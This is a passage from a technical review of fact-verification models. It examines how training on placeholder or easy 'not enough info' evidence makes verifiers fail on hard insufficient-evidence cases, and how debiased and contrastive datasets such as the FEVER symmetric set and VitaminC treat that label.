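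After placeholder training, the verifier gave NEI an average probability of 0.013 on the 54 hard cases, compared with 0.540 for support and 0.448 for refute. It chose support 87% of the time, so the average for support would have been much higher if its confidence in those verdicts had been high. Qiu and colleagues' description of the errors as high-confidence misclassification is therefore only partly right. The verifier confidently ruled out NEI but barely favored either of the other two labels. A confidence threshold might withhold many of these false verdicts, but it might also withhold many correct ones if the verifier's confidence was just as low when the evidence was decisive.

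### How good the hard-trained verifiers are

Training on hard families improves recall on hard cases, but it didn't produce a good verifier in this experiment. DeBERTa's macro-F1 on its own family was only 0.386 after training on cited evidence and 0.529 after training on near misses. Subtracting the NEI part from the three-label average leaves:

(3 × 0.386 − 0.578) / 2 = 0.29.

This score is the average F1 on support and refute for the verifier trained on cited evidence. The average is 0.46 for near-miss training and 0.53 for placeholder training. So the verifiers that did best on hard insufficiency were worse at telling support from refutation.

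The verifiers' NEI scores are also less impressive when compared with always answering NEI, which scores 0.51 on both cited evidence and near misses. The cited-trained verifier scored 0.578 on cited evidence and 0.508 on near misses. Its recall of 0.679 on the human-checked cases must therefore come partly from answering NEI too often. If its recall on the cited test was similar, about half of its NEI verdicts there were wrong.

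The near-miss-trained verifier was also uncertain. On the human-checked cases, it gave NEI an average probability of 0.398, compared with 0.324 for support and 0.277 for refute. NEI was usually the most probable label, but by a small margin.

Qiu and colleagues note that scores after hard training transfer more stably between the hard families, but this is partly because the scores start low. The collapse after placeholder training doesn't depend on this comparison, because a verifier that never predicts NEI on related evidence has failed regardless of how a hard-trained verifier scores.

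The small training set probably explains some of the weakness. The language-model experiment used 831 SciFact examples, and each single-family training set for the encoders was presumably about the same size.

### What the placeholder-trained verifier may have learned

If DeBERTa had learned only to answer NEI when the evidence is the placeholder, that would explain its perfect score on placeholders. It would not explain its 0.947 on position-biased evidence, which consists of real sentences, so DeBERTa must have learned something broader.

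A second set of human-checked examples pairs each claim with other text from the document that contains its decisive evidence. Annotators accepted 114 of 122 candidates as hard. One claim is that removing a chemical mark called H3K9me3 makes a cloning technique more efficient. The paired passage says that faulty reprogramming can cause developmental defects in embryos from that technique, but it doesn't mention the claimed effect.

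Placeholder-trained DeBERTa labelled 89.8% of these same-document cases NEI, after labelling none of the 54 other hard cases that way. The same-document evidence averages only 24 tokens and about one sentence, compared with 217 tokens for the larger pool of hard cases. The results therefore line up with length:

| NEI evidence | Average tokens | Result for placeholder-trained DeBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- |
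| Placeholder | 2 | NEI-F1 of 1.000 |
| Position-biased | 22 | NEI-F1 of 0.947 |
| Same document | 24 | NEI recall of 0.898 |
| Random | 182 | NEI-F1 of 0.000 |
| Cited | 212 | NEI-F1 of 0.000 |
| Near miss | 225 | NEI-F1 of 0.000 |

This suggests that DeBERTa learned to answer NEI when the evidence is short. A rule based on topic or coverage wouldn't fit, because DeBERTa never labelled random passages NEI, even though they are the furthest from the claim's topic and cover less of the claim than same-document evidence does.

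The length cue is an inference from the pattern of scores, and Qiu and colleagues did not isolate it. They tried to compare examples with matching length and coverage, but had too few to draw a conclusion. A classifier using only length, sentence count, overlap and coverage could separate same-document evidence from the other hard cases with 99.7% accuracy, so any of these features could contribute to the scores. A direct test would cut the near misses down to one sentence, or pad the placeholder with neutral text until it is as long as an abstract.

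The models also didn't all learn the same rule. Placeholder-trained SciBERT labelled none of the same-document cases NEI, even though it, like DeBERTa, scored perfectly on placeholders. It may have learned the marker's wording, or a much stricter limit on length. RoBERTa was between the two, with a recall of about one half.

Training on random passages seems to teach a different rule, which may be to detect missing word overlap. After this training, DeBERTa recognized nearly all the NEI evidence that contains few of the claim's words, whether long or short, including 94.7% of the same-document cases. Its scores fell sharply on the cited and near-miss families, where the evidence covers about half of the claim's words.

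### The same claim with decisive and insufficient evidence

A verifier could get high recall on the same-document cases by answering NEI to every short passage, so Qiu and colleagues also paired each of the 114 claims with its decisive evidence, which they call reference evidence. A verifier passes their strict test for a claim if it gives the right support or refute label with the decisive evidence and NEI with the insufficient evidence.

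SciBERT's results show why each pair needs a decisive passage as well as an insufficient one. After position-biased training, the model labelled nearly every passage NEI. It therefore recognized all the insufficient passages (recall 1.000), but it labelled only 0.6% of the decisive passages correctly and passed the strict test on only 0.6% of the pairs.

In the main experiment, position-trained DeBERTa had a perfect NEI-F1 on its own family, so it can't have labelled any decided example there NEI. In the paired test, however, one of its published predictions gives NEI a high probability with the insufficient passage and also answers NEI to the decisive one. Length probably explains the difference again. If the decisive evidence in the pairs consists of single sentences instead of whole abstracts, a verifier that learned to label short evidence NEI will label it NEI too.

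No model trained on a single family did well on both halves of the pairs. SciBERT's best strict score was 36.5%, after cited training, and RoBERTa's was 13.7%, after placeholder training. Even after near-miss training, RoBERTa labelled only 13.5% of the decisive passages correctly. The decisive evidence in training was long, so short decisive evidence may have been unfamiliar.

Qiu and colleagues also measured how much the probability of the correct support or refute label falls when insufficient evidence replaces the decisive evidence:

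Δ = P(y_ref | c, E_ref) − P(y_ref | c, E_hard).

For an ideal verifier, Δ would be close to 1. DeBERTa's averages ranged from 0.017 after near-miss training to 0.124 after random training. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the evidence affects not only NEI recall but also confidence in the support and refute labels. The effects are in the right direction but small. After near-miss training, the probability fell in only about 54% of the pairs, barely more often than chance.

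The average drop after placeholder training, 0.112, also bears on the length cue. This verifier answered NEI to 89.8% of the insufficient passages, so it probably gave the correct support or refute label little probability there. If it had given that label a high probability with the decisive evidence, the average drop would have been much larger. So it probably judged much of the decisive evidence insufficient too, although Qiu and colleagues don't report its accuracy on that evidence.

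Some individual predictions look like real judgments of sufficiency. For a claim that cholesterol makes certain muscle cells express a gene called KLF4, a random-trained DeBERTa gave support a probability of 0.594 when given the decisive evidence, and gave NEI a probability of 0.978 when given a sentence from the same document instead. But one pair can't show whether the verifier responded to the missing finding or to the lower overlap.

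### Training on several families at once

A real dataset may contain more than one kind of NEI evidence, so Qiu and colleagues also trained DeBERTa on mixtures. The easy mixture combines placeholders, position-biased sentences and random passages. The hard mixture combines near misses and cited evidence, and the balanced mixture uses all five families. The last column shows recall on the 54 human-checked cases, and the other columns show NEI-F1.

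| Training mixture | Placeholder | Random | Cited | Near miss | Human-checked recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 0.989 | 0.960 | 0.273 | 0.379 | 0.178 |
| Hard | 0.754 | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.662 | 0.770 |
| Balanced | 0.903 | 0.901 | 0.803 | 0.802 | 0.915 |

Variety alone did not improve recall on the human-checked cases. The easy mixture covers three families but scored slightly lower than random passages alone, which gave a recall of 0.216. A verifier can fit all three easy families by answering NEI when the evidence is short or shares few words with the claim.

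The balanced mixture did much better, but part of its advantage is hard to explain by variety. It beat the hard mixture by about 0.14 on near misses and 0.15 on cited evidence, even though only two of its five families are hard. Qiu and colleagues say the mixtures combine the single-family sets but don't give the number of training examples. If they pooled all the rows, the balanced mixture would be two and a half times as large as the hard one and would repeat the same support and refute examples more often. With a dataset this small, the extra training could explain much of the difference.

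Having more rows can't be the whole explanation, because the easy mixture would also have had more rows than a single-family set. Hard examples clearly matter, but how much the balanced mixture gained from the easy ones remains uncertain.

### Fine-tuning Qwen on placeholders

Qiu and colleagues controlled for this in their language-model experiment. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters that can already follow instructions. They first tested it without further training, then fine-tuned it with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

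Each of the three training sets had 831 examples: 343 support, 194 refute and 294 NEI. The sets used the same claims and the same support and refute evidence, and differed only in the evidence for the NEI examples, each of which appeared once per set. All three shared one development set and one learning rate, which Qiu and colleagues chose for its average performance across the sets.

| Qwen version | Placeholder NEI-F1 | Hard NEI-F1 | Human-checked recall | Refute F1 |
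| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 0.847 | 0.793 | 0.963 | 0.532 |
| Placeholders only | 1.000 | 0.054 | 0.011 | 0.645 |
| Hard mixture | 0.920 | 0.834 | 0.900 | 0.784 |
| Balanced mixture | 0.955 | 0.817 | 0.856 | 0.795 |

Hard NEI-F1 is the average for near misses and cited evidence, and the fine-tuned rows are averages over five seeds.

Before fine-tuning, Qwen recognized hard cases of insufficient evidence almost as well as it recognized placeholders. Training on 294 uninformative placeholder NEI examples removed nearly all of its ability to recognize the hard cases. It had originally recognized 52 of 54 human-checked cases, but across five runs after training it recognized about 3 of 270. The collapse can therefore happen even in a model that could already do the task.

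The placeholder-trained model also got worse on other easy families. Its NEI-F1 on position-biased and random evidence averaged only about 0.34, although this varied a lot between runs. Meanwhile, its refute F1 rose from 0.532 to 0.645. Its placeholder performance also improved, so someone who tracked only those two measures would have missed the decline.

The original model's human-checked recall of 0.963 is partly due to predicting NEI too often. It predicted NEI in 45.3% of the main tests, where the correct share is 34.5%, and refute in only 9.3%, where the correct share is 22.6%. After balanced training, the shares were within 0.2 percentage points of the correct ones. Recall fell to 0.856, but this doesn't mean that balanced training made Qwen worse overall. In the paired test, balanced training raised the share of claims with both labels right from 53.5% to 65.4%, while placeholder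 training reduced it to 12.6%.

With the number of examples fixed, the balanced mixture no longer beat the hard one on hard evidence (0.817 versus 0.834). This makes it more likely that extra examples helped DeBERTa's balanced mixture, though the two models could also respond differently to the same data.

Qiu and colleagues also ran Qwen without evidence and with evidence from other claims. The model almost always answered NEI, the correct label in both cases, so it apparently wasn't recovering support and refute labels from the claim alone or from memorized SciFact data. The researchers don't treat this as proof that SciFact was absent from Qwen's pretraining data, since a model can have seen a dataset without this test revealing it.

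They had also planned to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but it failed a stability requirement they had set beforehand. Reordering the labels in the prompt changed its NEI-F1 by as much as 0.222, compared with 0.032 for Qwen. The fine-tuning result therefore comes from a single language model and a single training method.

### Checks on FEVER and HoVer

Qiu and colleagues found the same collapse on parts of two Wikipedia datasets, but these checks are weaker than the SciFact experiment. On FEVER, the word-counting classifier that scored perfectly on placeholders had an NEI-F1 of 0.000 on near misses and random passages. Such a classifier is almost certain to fail this way, because the placeholder's words perfectly predict NEI in training and never appear in the other tests.

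The HoVer check is more informative about partial evidence. Qiu and colleagues created its NEI examples by removing one of the facts that a claim needs. A placeholder-trained verifier labelled none of these examples NEI and labelled 43% of them supported. At least some of this false support was confident. For the claim that Brett Herron's team plays in two particular rugby competitions, the verifier gave support a probability of 0.981 even though a required fact was missing.

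A verifier trained on evidence with missing facts had an NEI-F1 of 0.835 on the same kind of evidence and 0.973 on placeholders. It may have learned to recognize a complete chain of facts, or used the shorter length of the incomplete evidence as a cue. Nobody checked by hand whether the remaining facts were insufficient.

### Limits and related results

All the human checks and the full comparison of training families use SciFact, which is an awkward dataset for this purpose. The same team ran a pilot for *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) in which they made insufficient examples by removing or replacing SciFact's decisive sentences. Classifiers that used only word overlap, only the evidence, or only length had macro-F1 scores 1.41, 1.29 and 1.21 times that of the model they wanted to test. They kept the pilot only as a caution and moved their main experiment to HotpotQA. The NEI-CAP examples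 come from different procedures, so these ratios don't carry over directly, but they show how easily a small scientific dataset can acquire strong surface cues.

The HotpotQA version was harder to solve with shortcuts. Using overlap alone gave a macro-F1 of 0.610, compared with 0.895 for the SURE-RAG verifier, whose training data included partial, related and irrelevant evidence. But on HaluBench, a collection of answers with and without hallucinations, the verifier's F1 for detecting unsafe answers was only 0.334, while GPT-4o's was 0.739. The verifier's strong result on several constructed types of insufficient evidence didn't carry over to more natural errors, although HaluBench also has longer answers and different labels, so insufficiency isn't the only thing that changed.

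No other team seems to have published a replication of the NEI-CAP experiment or a reply to it, but research on question answering has reached a similar conclusion. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) measured how often a score ranks a sufficient example above an insufficient one, so 0.5 is chance. Counting how many of the question's words appear in the passage scored 0.993 when the insufficient examples used unrelated questions, but only 0.573 when annotators had written unanswerable questions about the passage itself.

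Chen and colleagues also found that removing one cue can leave another. On HotpotQA, they replaced a required passage with a distractor, and a score based on the passage with the lowest word coverage was right in 94.1% of pairs. Adding the same 20 passages to both versions in each pair reduced this to 51.0%. A classifier that never saw the question still scored 0.743, so the replaced passages differed in some other way. These experiments compare scoring methods across constructions and don't repeat the training comparison, but they support the view that one insufficiency score can't represent all kinds of missing evidence.

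*You Only Pass Once* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest parallel to the Qwen result, also using Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers trained the model with LoRA to judge whether a context contains an answer. On datasets outside its training data, the trained model lost 22 percentage points of accuracy and did worse than the original model did when asked directly. Reading the judgment from a fixed direction in the model's internal activations lost less than 3 points. The information was therefore available in the model, and fine-tuning seems to have replaced a general judgment with one that suited the training set. The datasets differ in more than how their unanswerable examples were built, so this result doesn't show that the construction caused the drop in accuracy.

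Shao (2026), in *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, shuffled evidence between examples and found that the outputs of four transformer models on FEVER depended strongly on which evidence they received. The models could still be relying on artifacts such as passage length, because a verifier that answers NEI to short passages also depends on its evidence.

### Reporting scores by family

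An overall NEI score can hide a verifier's failure on near misses, the NEI examples that require judging the evidence. Suppose 90% of a test set's NEI examples have placeholders and 10% have near misses. A verifier that recognizes every placeholder, misses every near miss and never labels a decided example NEI has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.9, so its NEI-F1 is 0.95.

Qiu and colleagues recommend that researchers record the construction family of every NEI example and report a score for each family, including the worst. They also ask for false support and false refute rates, and an audit of surface features such as length and overlap. They want researchers to describe how the model was trained, because a model that does well before fine-tuning may not do well afterwards. If a result depends on hard examples, researchers should state which ones people have checked and give confidence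 intervals if there are few.

The results suggest testing with at least two families of insufficient evidence. One should have an obvious shortcut and serve only as a control, and the other should contain related but insufficient passages that people have checked. The choice should depend on the passages that a system's search returns. A system that retrieves scientific abstracts needs tests with abstracts that omit the finding, while a system that combines facts from several articles needs tests with a fact missing. The paired results also suggest adding short, decisive passages.

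## What debiased and contrastive datasets change

Qiu and colleagues changed the evidence that verifiers saw with NEI claims. Most earlier attempts to remove artifacts focused on the claims, where phrases such as "did not" predict the refute label. Researchers wrote test sets in which these phrases no longer predict the label, changed how verifiers train, and collected data that pairs one claim with several pieces of evidence. Verifiers got better at separating support from refutation, but hardly anyone measured whether they also got better at NEI.

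### The FEVER symmetric set

In 2019, Schuster and colleagues took FEVER claim-evidence pairs and wrote a second claim and evidence sentence for each. The new pair has the same label as the original but states a contrary fact. Pairing each claim with the other claim's evidence produces two more pairs with the opposite label.

| Claim | Evidence | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tim Roth is an English actor. | Roth is an English actor and director. | Support |
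| Tim Roth is an American actor. | Roth is an American actor and director. | Support |
| Tim Roth is an English actor. | Roth is an American actor and director. | Refute |
| Tim Roth is an American actor. | Roth is an English actor and director. | Refute |

Each claim and each evidence sentence appears once with each label, so a classifier that sees only one of the two texts can't get more than half of the pairs right. Word overlap can still help, because the claim and the evidence give the same nationality only in the supported pairs. Overlap is misleading in another set of four pairs, where a sentence saying that Magic Johnson played only for the Giants supports the claim that he did not play for the Lakers.

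The set has 956 pairs. They were built from 99 supported and 140 refuted pairs that NSMN, the leading system from the first FEVER competition, had classified correctly. All three verifiers in the study did much worse on the generated pairs than on FEVER's own supported and refuted pairs.

| Verifier | FEVER pairs | Generated pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% |
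| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% |

BERT must have used the evidence to some extent, even though its 58.3% looks close to guessing. A verifier that ignored the evidence would get at most two of the four pairs in each group right. The set of generated pairs seems to exclude the originals, so a verifier that got the original right could get at most one of the three new pairs right, and would probably have scored lower than BERT.

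The set has no NEI pairs because Schuster and colleagues considered them "easy to generate". That is true of pairs made with placeholders or random passages, but hard NEI examples are difficult to produce. More than a tenth of the near misses and cited passages that Qiu and colleagues checked were not valid NEI examples.

One example that Schuster and colleagues use to explain their method seems to contain an NEI pair by accident. The new claim is that Stanley Williams moved from Cuba to California when he was 15. The original evidence, as printed, says only that he belonged to a street gang with roots in Los Angeles. The design requires the label "support" for this pair, but the evidence mentions neither Cuba nor his age. Such cases are probably uncommon, since two people who relabelled 285 pairs, with NEI as an option, agreed with the dataset's labels 94% of the time. Still, a verifier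 that judged sufficiency strictly would be marked wrong on them.

### Re-weighting the training claims

Writing a symmetric training set would have cost too much, so Schuster and colleagues changed how much each existing example counts. They give training example i a weight of 1 + αᵢ, where αᵢ can't be negative. For each phrase w and label c, they then calculate the weighted share of claims containing w that have label c:

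b(w, c) = Σ (1 + αᵢ) over claims with w and label c / Σ (1 + αᵢ) over all claims with w.

Suppose ten claims contain "did not", of which eight are refuted, one is supported and one is NEI. With equal weights, the refute share is 0.8. If the supported claim and the NEI claim each get a weight of 8, all three labels have a share of 8/24, and the phrase no longer predicts anything. Real claims contain many phrases, so a weight that balances one can unbalance another. Schuster and colleagues therefore choose all the weights together by minimizing

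Σ_w max_c b(w, c) + λ‖α‖₂,

where the second term discourages very large weights. They then train the verifier as usual, multiplying each example's loss by its weight. On FEVER, this reduced the refute share for "did not" from 0.83 to 0.35 and for "yet to" from 0.90 to 0.33.

Re-weighting raised BERT's accuracy on the generated pairs from 58.3% to 61.6% but lowered its accuracy on FEVER's own pairs from 86.2% to 84.6%. ESIM gained 3.4 points on the generated pairs and lost 4.8 on FEVER's. A drop on FEVER's pairs is expected, because the cues also work on its development set. But BERT's drop may have been due to chance. When Schuster, Shah and colleagues later repeated the experiment with five random seeds, BERT's accuracy rose from 57.5% to 61.6% on the generated pairs and stayed at about 86% on FEVER's.

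The training data includes NEI claims, so re-weighting also changes what the verifier learns about them. In the example above, the NEI claim with "did not" counts eight times as much as before. This might improve NEI recall on negated claims, but a two-label test can't detect any improvement. The weights depend only on the claims, so if every NEI claim came with a placeholder, the placeholder would predict NEI just as well after re-weighting.

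### Twelve later methods

At least twelve papers from 2019 to 2023 propose a way to reduce this kind of bias and test it on the symmetric set or a later version. Five of them train the verifier to rely less on what a simpler model can predict. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) does this by training the verifier alongside a claim-only classifier. Its "product of experts" version adds the two models' log-probabilities before calculating the loss, so the verifier gains little from repeating what the classifier can predict from the claim alone. A second version, debiased focal loss, multiplies each example's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability that the claim-only classifier gives the correct label. With γ = 2, an example with p = 0.9 has a weight of 0.01, while one with p = 0.3 has a weight of 0.49. Product of experts gained 9.8 points on the symmetric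 set, and debiased focal loss gained 7.5.

*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) replaces the claim-only classifier with a deliberately weak model that sees both texts. *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) tries to avoid lowering performance on the original data. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) doesn't require researchers to know the bias in advance. *Guide the Learner* (2023) adjusts the product of experts according to which words the models rely on.

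*Debiasing Masks* (2022), *Robust Natural Language Understanding with Residual Attention Debiasing* (2023) and *CausalAPM* (2023) change the verifier's internal workings. Three other papers change the training data. *CrossAug* (2021) automates the four-way design by generating a new claim and new evidence and crossing them with the originals. *IBADR* (2023) refines the dataset over several rounds, and *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2020) fine-tunes on symmetric pairs. *Counterfactual Debiasing for Fact Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does not change training and instead removes the claim's influence when the verifier makes a prediction.

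None of the twelve seems to report a separate NEI score. Thorne pointed out that Schuster and colleagues had analysed only two labels and that including NEI changes how a model behaves. He trained and tested on all three FEVER labels, but he too reports only overall accuracy. Some work with language models removes the label from the options. For example, the fact-verification prompt in *Causal Prompting* (2024) tells the model to answer either "SUPPORTS" or "REFUTES".

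The gains on the other two labels are also hard to compare. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation* reached 66.3% with its product of experts, but *IBADR* lists the same method at 62.2% on the first version of the symmetric set. That difference is as large as the gain from re-weighting. *Learning from others' mistakes* credits Schuster and colleagues with 57.5%, the score of their untreated baseline. Their re-weighted BERT scored 61.6%, higher than the weak-model method's 60.0%. Better scores also don't prove that a verifier has discarded the cues. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) argues that debiasing can make the biased information easier to extract from a model's internal representations.

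Methods built around a claim-only classifier could even strengthen a shortcut in the evidence. The classifier's input doesn't include the evidence placeholder, so an NEI claim with neutral wording and an empty evidence field keeps most of its weight in training. The verifier can then reduce its loss by learning that empty fields mean NEI. Nobody seems to have tested this, though it would only require training a debiased verifier on placeholders and testing it on near misses.

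### Fine-tuning without the third label

Thorne and Vlachos provide the best indication of how two-label data can affect NEI. They fine-tuned verifiers on 708 pairs from an expanded symmetric set and tested them on another 712. They had first trained the verifiers on all three FEVER labels, with NEI evidence sampled from the Wikipedia page closest to the claim.

| Verifier and training | FEVER, three labels | Symmetric set, two labels |
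| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, original | 86.9% | 74.8% |
| BERT, fine-tuned on symmetric pairs | 78.8% | 87.1% |
| BERT, fine-tuned with EWC | 82.2% | 85.1% |
| BERT, symmetric pairs mixed into FEVER | 86.9% | 79.2% |
| RoBERTa, original | 88.1% | 78.3% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on symmetric pairs | 82.5% | 91.0% |
| RoBERTa, symmetric pairs mixed into FEVER | 88.1% | 87.0% |

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to parameters that mattered for the original task. It adds Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)² to the loss, where θᵢ* is a parameter's value before fine-tuning and Fᵢ estimates how sensitive the original predictions are to that parameter.

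Thorne and Vlachos attribute the loss on FEVER to the missing NEI label. Several rounds of training on pairs that are never NEI can teach a verifier to stop predicting that label. They saw an extreme case in natural language inference, where a model fine-tuned only on contradictions predicted nothing else. Each label makes up a third of the FEVER development set, so if NEI claims account for all of BERT's 8-point loss, its NEI recall fell by about 24 points. The actual drop is unknown without results by label.

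*ProoFVer* (2021) reports similar losses and gives the same explanation. Two standard verifiers, KGAT and CorefBERT, each lost more than 9 points on FEVER after fine-tuning on symmetric pairs, while ProoFVer lost less than 3. ProoFVer links each phrase in the claim to a phrase in the evidence, labels the logical relation between them, and derives the verdict from those relations. For the claim that Prague Castle "feeds" over 1.8 million visitors a year, it linked "feeds" to "attracting" in the evidence, marked the two words as unrelated and returned NEI. It also scored 81.7% on the symmetric set before fine-tuning, compared with 68.5% for CorefBERT. Such a verifier may be less likely to lose its NEI class, although the paper credits how ProoFVer is trained and doesn't report NEI separately.

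Mixing the symmetric pairs into the FEVER data avoided the overall loss and, for RoBERTa, kept most of the gain. A dataset without NEI examples therefore doesn't have to damage a three-label verifier. The main risk seems to be training on it last.

### What VitaminC's NEI pairs control for

VitaminC, which takes its evidence from Wikipedia edits, does include NEI. Each NEI claim also appears with a version of the same evidence sentence that supports it, so a model can't identify NEI pairs by topic mismatch. Schuster and colleagues told annotators to avoid copying exact phrases from the evidence into claims, and report that claims and evidence share more two-word phrases in VitaminC's NEI pairs than in FEVER's.

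Evidence length is also less informative than in the SciFact experiment. All the evidence consists of single sentences, with a median of 26 words in the numerical subset used by *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, so a rule that treats anything shorter than an abstract as insufficient would be useless. The version without the fact may still be a few words shorter. Training on single sentences also does not train a verifier to detect missing information in a long passage or across several documents.

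Schuster and colleagues report a claim-only score of 50% but don't break it down by label, so the score doesn't rule out a cue for NEI in the wording of the claims.

### Whether VitaminC improves NEI

The main results come from ALBERT, a relative of BERT that uses fewer parameters. The table shows accuracy for the larger of two versions. Adversarial FEVER contains claims that participants in the FEVER 2.0 competition wrote to defeat FEVER-trained systems. ANLI is a natural language inference dataset that crowd workers wrote to fool models. Its "neutral" label is the closest to NEI.

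| Test set | Labels | Trained on FEVER | Trained on VitaminC | Trained on both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VitaminC, real edits | 3 | 58.6% | 88.6% | 88.9% |
| FEVER | 3 | 96.5% | 76.0% | 96.1% |
| ANLI | 3 | 36.0% | 42.7% | 40.3% |
| FEVER symmetric set | 2 | 87.1% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Adversarial FEVER | 2 | 72.6% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

The evidence for improvement on supported and refuted claims is strong. Schuster and colleagues also trained verifiers on 100,000 examples each, varying the proportions of FEVER and VitaminC and using only supported and refuted pairs. Accuracy on the adversarial and symmetric sets rose with the share of VitaminC data. The gain in robustness therefore didn't depend on a larger training set or on VitaminC's NEI examples.

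There are no separate scores for NEI, but the totals give a lower limit on NEI recall. The test set of real edits has 17,306 supported, 9,907 refuted and 7,268 NEI pairs, so a verifier that never predicted NEI could get at most 78.9% of all pairs right. To reach 88.6%, the VitaminC-trained verifier must have labeled at least 46% of the NEI pairs correctly. Its NEI recall would be that low only if it made no mistakes on the other labels, so it is probably higher. The FEVER-trained verifier's 58.6% is compatible with any NEI recall from 0 to 100%, so the size of the improvement in NEI recall is uncertain even on VitaminC itself.

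Similar arithmetic suggests that some of the ability carries over. The VitaminC-trained verifier scored 79% on MultiNLI without training on it. If a third of the test examples are neutral, it must have recognized at least 37% of them. The same calculation for FEVER gives a lower limit of 28%. A FEVER-trained verifier scored only 38% on MultiNLI, but errors on neutral examples alone can't explain this, because it would have scored about 67% if it had labeled all the other examples correctly.

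Given these limits, the experiment doesn't show that VitaminC teaches a model to judge in general whether evidence is sufficient. FEVER's NEI evidence here consisted of random sentences from the article that best matched the claim, and many of those sentences are probably easy to dismiss. A more informative experiment would test a VitaminC-trained verifier on the hard cases from SciFact and compare it with one trained on the same number of VitaminC pairs but no NEI examples.

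Another experiment uses NEI to find the decisive words in a sentence. Schuster and colleagues trained a model to hide as few words as possible while making a fixed verifier change its verdict to NEI. Compared with the words people had marked, the hidden words scored an F1 of only 0.37, or 0.47 when the model also learned from Wikipedia edits. The verifier may have switched to NEI for the wrong reasons, but the low scores may also reflect the model's failure to find the right words to hide.

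### Other adversarial sets and recent results

Adversarial FEVER originally included "not enough info" (NEI) claims, but Schuster and colleagues used only the 766 supported and refuted ones. VitaminC training scored 82.5% on these claims and *ProoFVer* reports 82.8%, but neither result measures how well a model recognizes insufficient evidence.

Some attacks could produce NEI claims, for example by adding an unverifiable detail to a claim that the evidence supports. According to *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), researchers had developed only three defence strategies, which covered 10 of 38 attacks on claims. One of these defences, by Xu and colleagues, improved BERT by around 10 points on supported and refuted claims. Atanasova and colleagues addressed NEI more directly by adding training examples with pieces of evidence removed.

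ANLI keeps its neutral label, but even the VitaminC-trained verifier scored only 42.7% on the dataset, compared with about 33% for guessing among three labels. An overall score this low, with no breakdown by label, is weak evidence of how well the verifier handles neutral examples.

Models can also make the opposite error and abstain when the evidence is sufficient. Schuster and colleagues gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, six worked examples and 17 claims that the evidence either supported or refuted. It answered "neither" to eight of them, including a claim about whether Germany had more than 400 confirmed coronavirus cases, although the evidence gave the number as 444. The sample is tiny and the model is long out of date, but a test without NEI pairs would count such answers as ordinary errors and would not show why the model gave them.

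Newer work hasn't filled the gap. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, from October 2026, builds 5,227 contrastive pairs from VitaminC's test set, none of which include NEI. On real-world claims, *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* reports that no system in the second AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on "not enough evidence" or on conflicting evidence. AVeriTeC isn't a contrastive set, though, and its systems have to search for evidence themselves, so poor searches could explain part of the low scores.

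### Whether failure proves a shortcut

A verifier may fail on a contrastive set because it learned a shortcut, or because the new examples are harder or stranger than those it trained on. There is good reason to suspect both with the symmetric set. Some of its evidence contradicts well-known facts, such as a sentence saying that Aristotle never visited Athens, and a model that learned otherwise in pretraining may give that evidence too little weight. Some of the wording is also unusual.

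Later verifiers trained on the same FEVER claims did much better. The larger ALBERT scored 87.1%, even though the cues in its training data hadn't changed. Stronger models may rely less on those cues, or they may be better at comparing sentences. Part of the improvement could come from the test, since the expanded set seems to include the original FEVER pairs, which are easy for FEVER-trained verifiers.

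Debiasing experiments help separate the two explanations because they change the training but not the test. In the five-seed experiment, BERT's accuracy was 28 points lower on the generated pairs than on FEVER's own, and re-weighting recovered 4 of those points. The product of experts recovered about 10 points of a 29-point gap. Claim cues therefore probably explain at least a third of the drop. The share could be larger, since neither method removes every cue. However, both methods also make training concentrate on harder examples, which might improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to the cues.

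A verifier that relies only on the claim should give the same verdict whichever evidence sentence it receives. The smaller ALBERT, trained on FEVER, changed its verdict on only 56% of FEVER claims when the evidence changed. Adding VitaminC to its training raised this to 86%. But a verifier could also keep its verdict because it overlooked one altered word in a long sentence. Checking whether the unchanged verdicts match those of a claim-only classifier could distinguish the two causes.

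Fine-tuning is harder to interpret. Training on about 700 symmetric pairs raised BERT's score from 74.8% to 87.1%, so the model was capable of the task. It may have stopped relying on cues in the claims, adapted to the new style, or stopped answering NEI on a test where NEI is always wrong. Counting NEI verdicts before and after fine-tuning would help show which explanation is right.

Adversarial examples can also have wrong labels, especially if a program generates them. Thorne therefore takes the share of correct examples into account when scoring an attack. Otherwise, an attack could look effective because it produced nonsense that no verifier could classify.

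The SciFact experiment by Qiu and colleagues holds up better against the same objection. Its near misses are long, related passages, much like the support and refute evidence that the placeholder-trained verifiers were trained on, so unfamiliar text probably doesn't explain the recall of zero. The cases weren't too difficult either, since Qwen correctly classified nearly all the human-checked ones before fine-tuning. The paired test is weaker evidence because its decisive and insufficient passages can differ in length, style and specificity. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a change of verdict can't be attributed to sufficiency alone.

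## What happens when part of the evidence is removed

Most contrastive datasets leave out NEI, and datasets that keep it often take the NEI evidence from a different source than the rest. Deletion offers a way around both problems. If a passage settles a claim and someone removes a necessary part, the remainder has the same subject and style as before but is no longer sufficient. Aly and colleagues used deletion to get extra NEI training examples for FEVEROUS. In 2022, Atanasova and colleagues used it to test verifiers, and had people check whether each deletion mattered. (The reverse problem, a claim that misleads by leaving out context, is the subject of work by Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*.)

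### Deleting phrases and sentences

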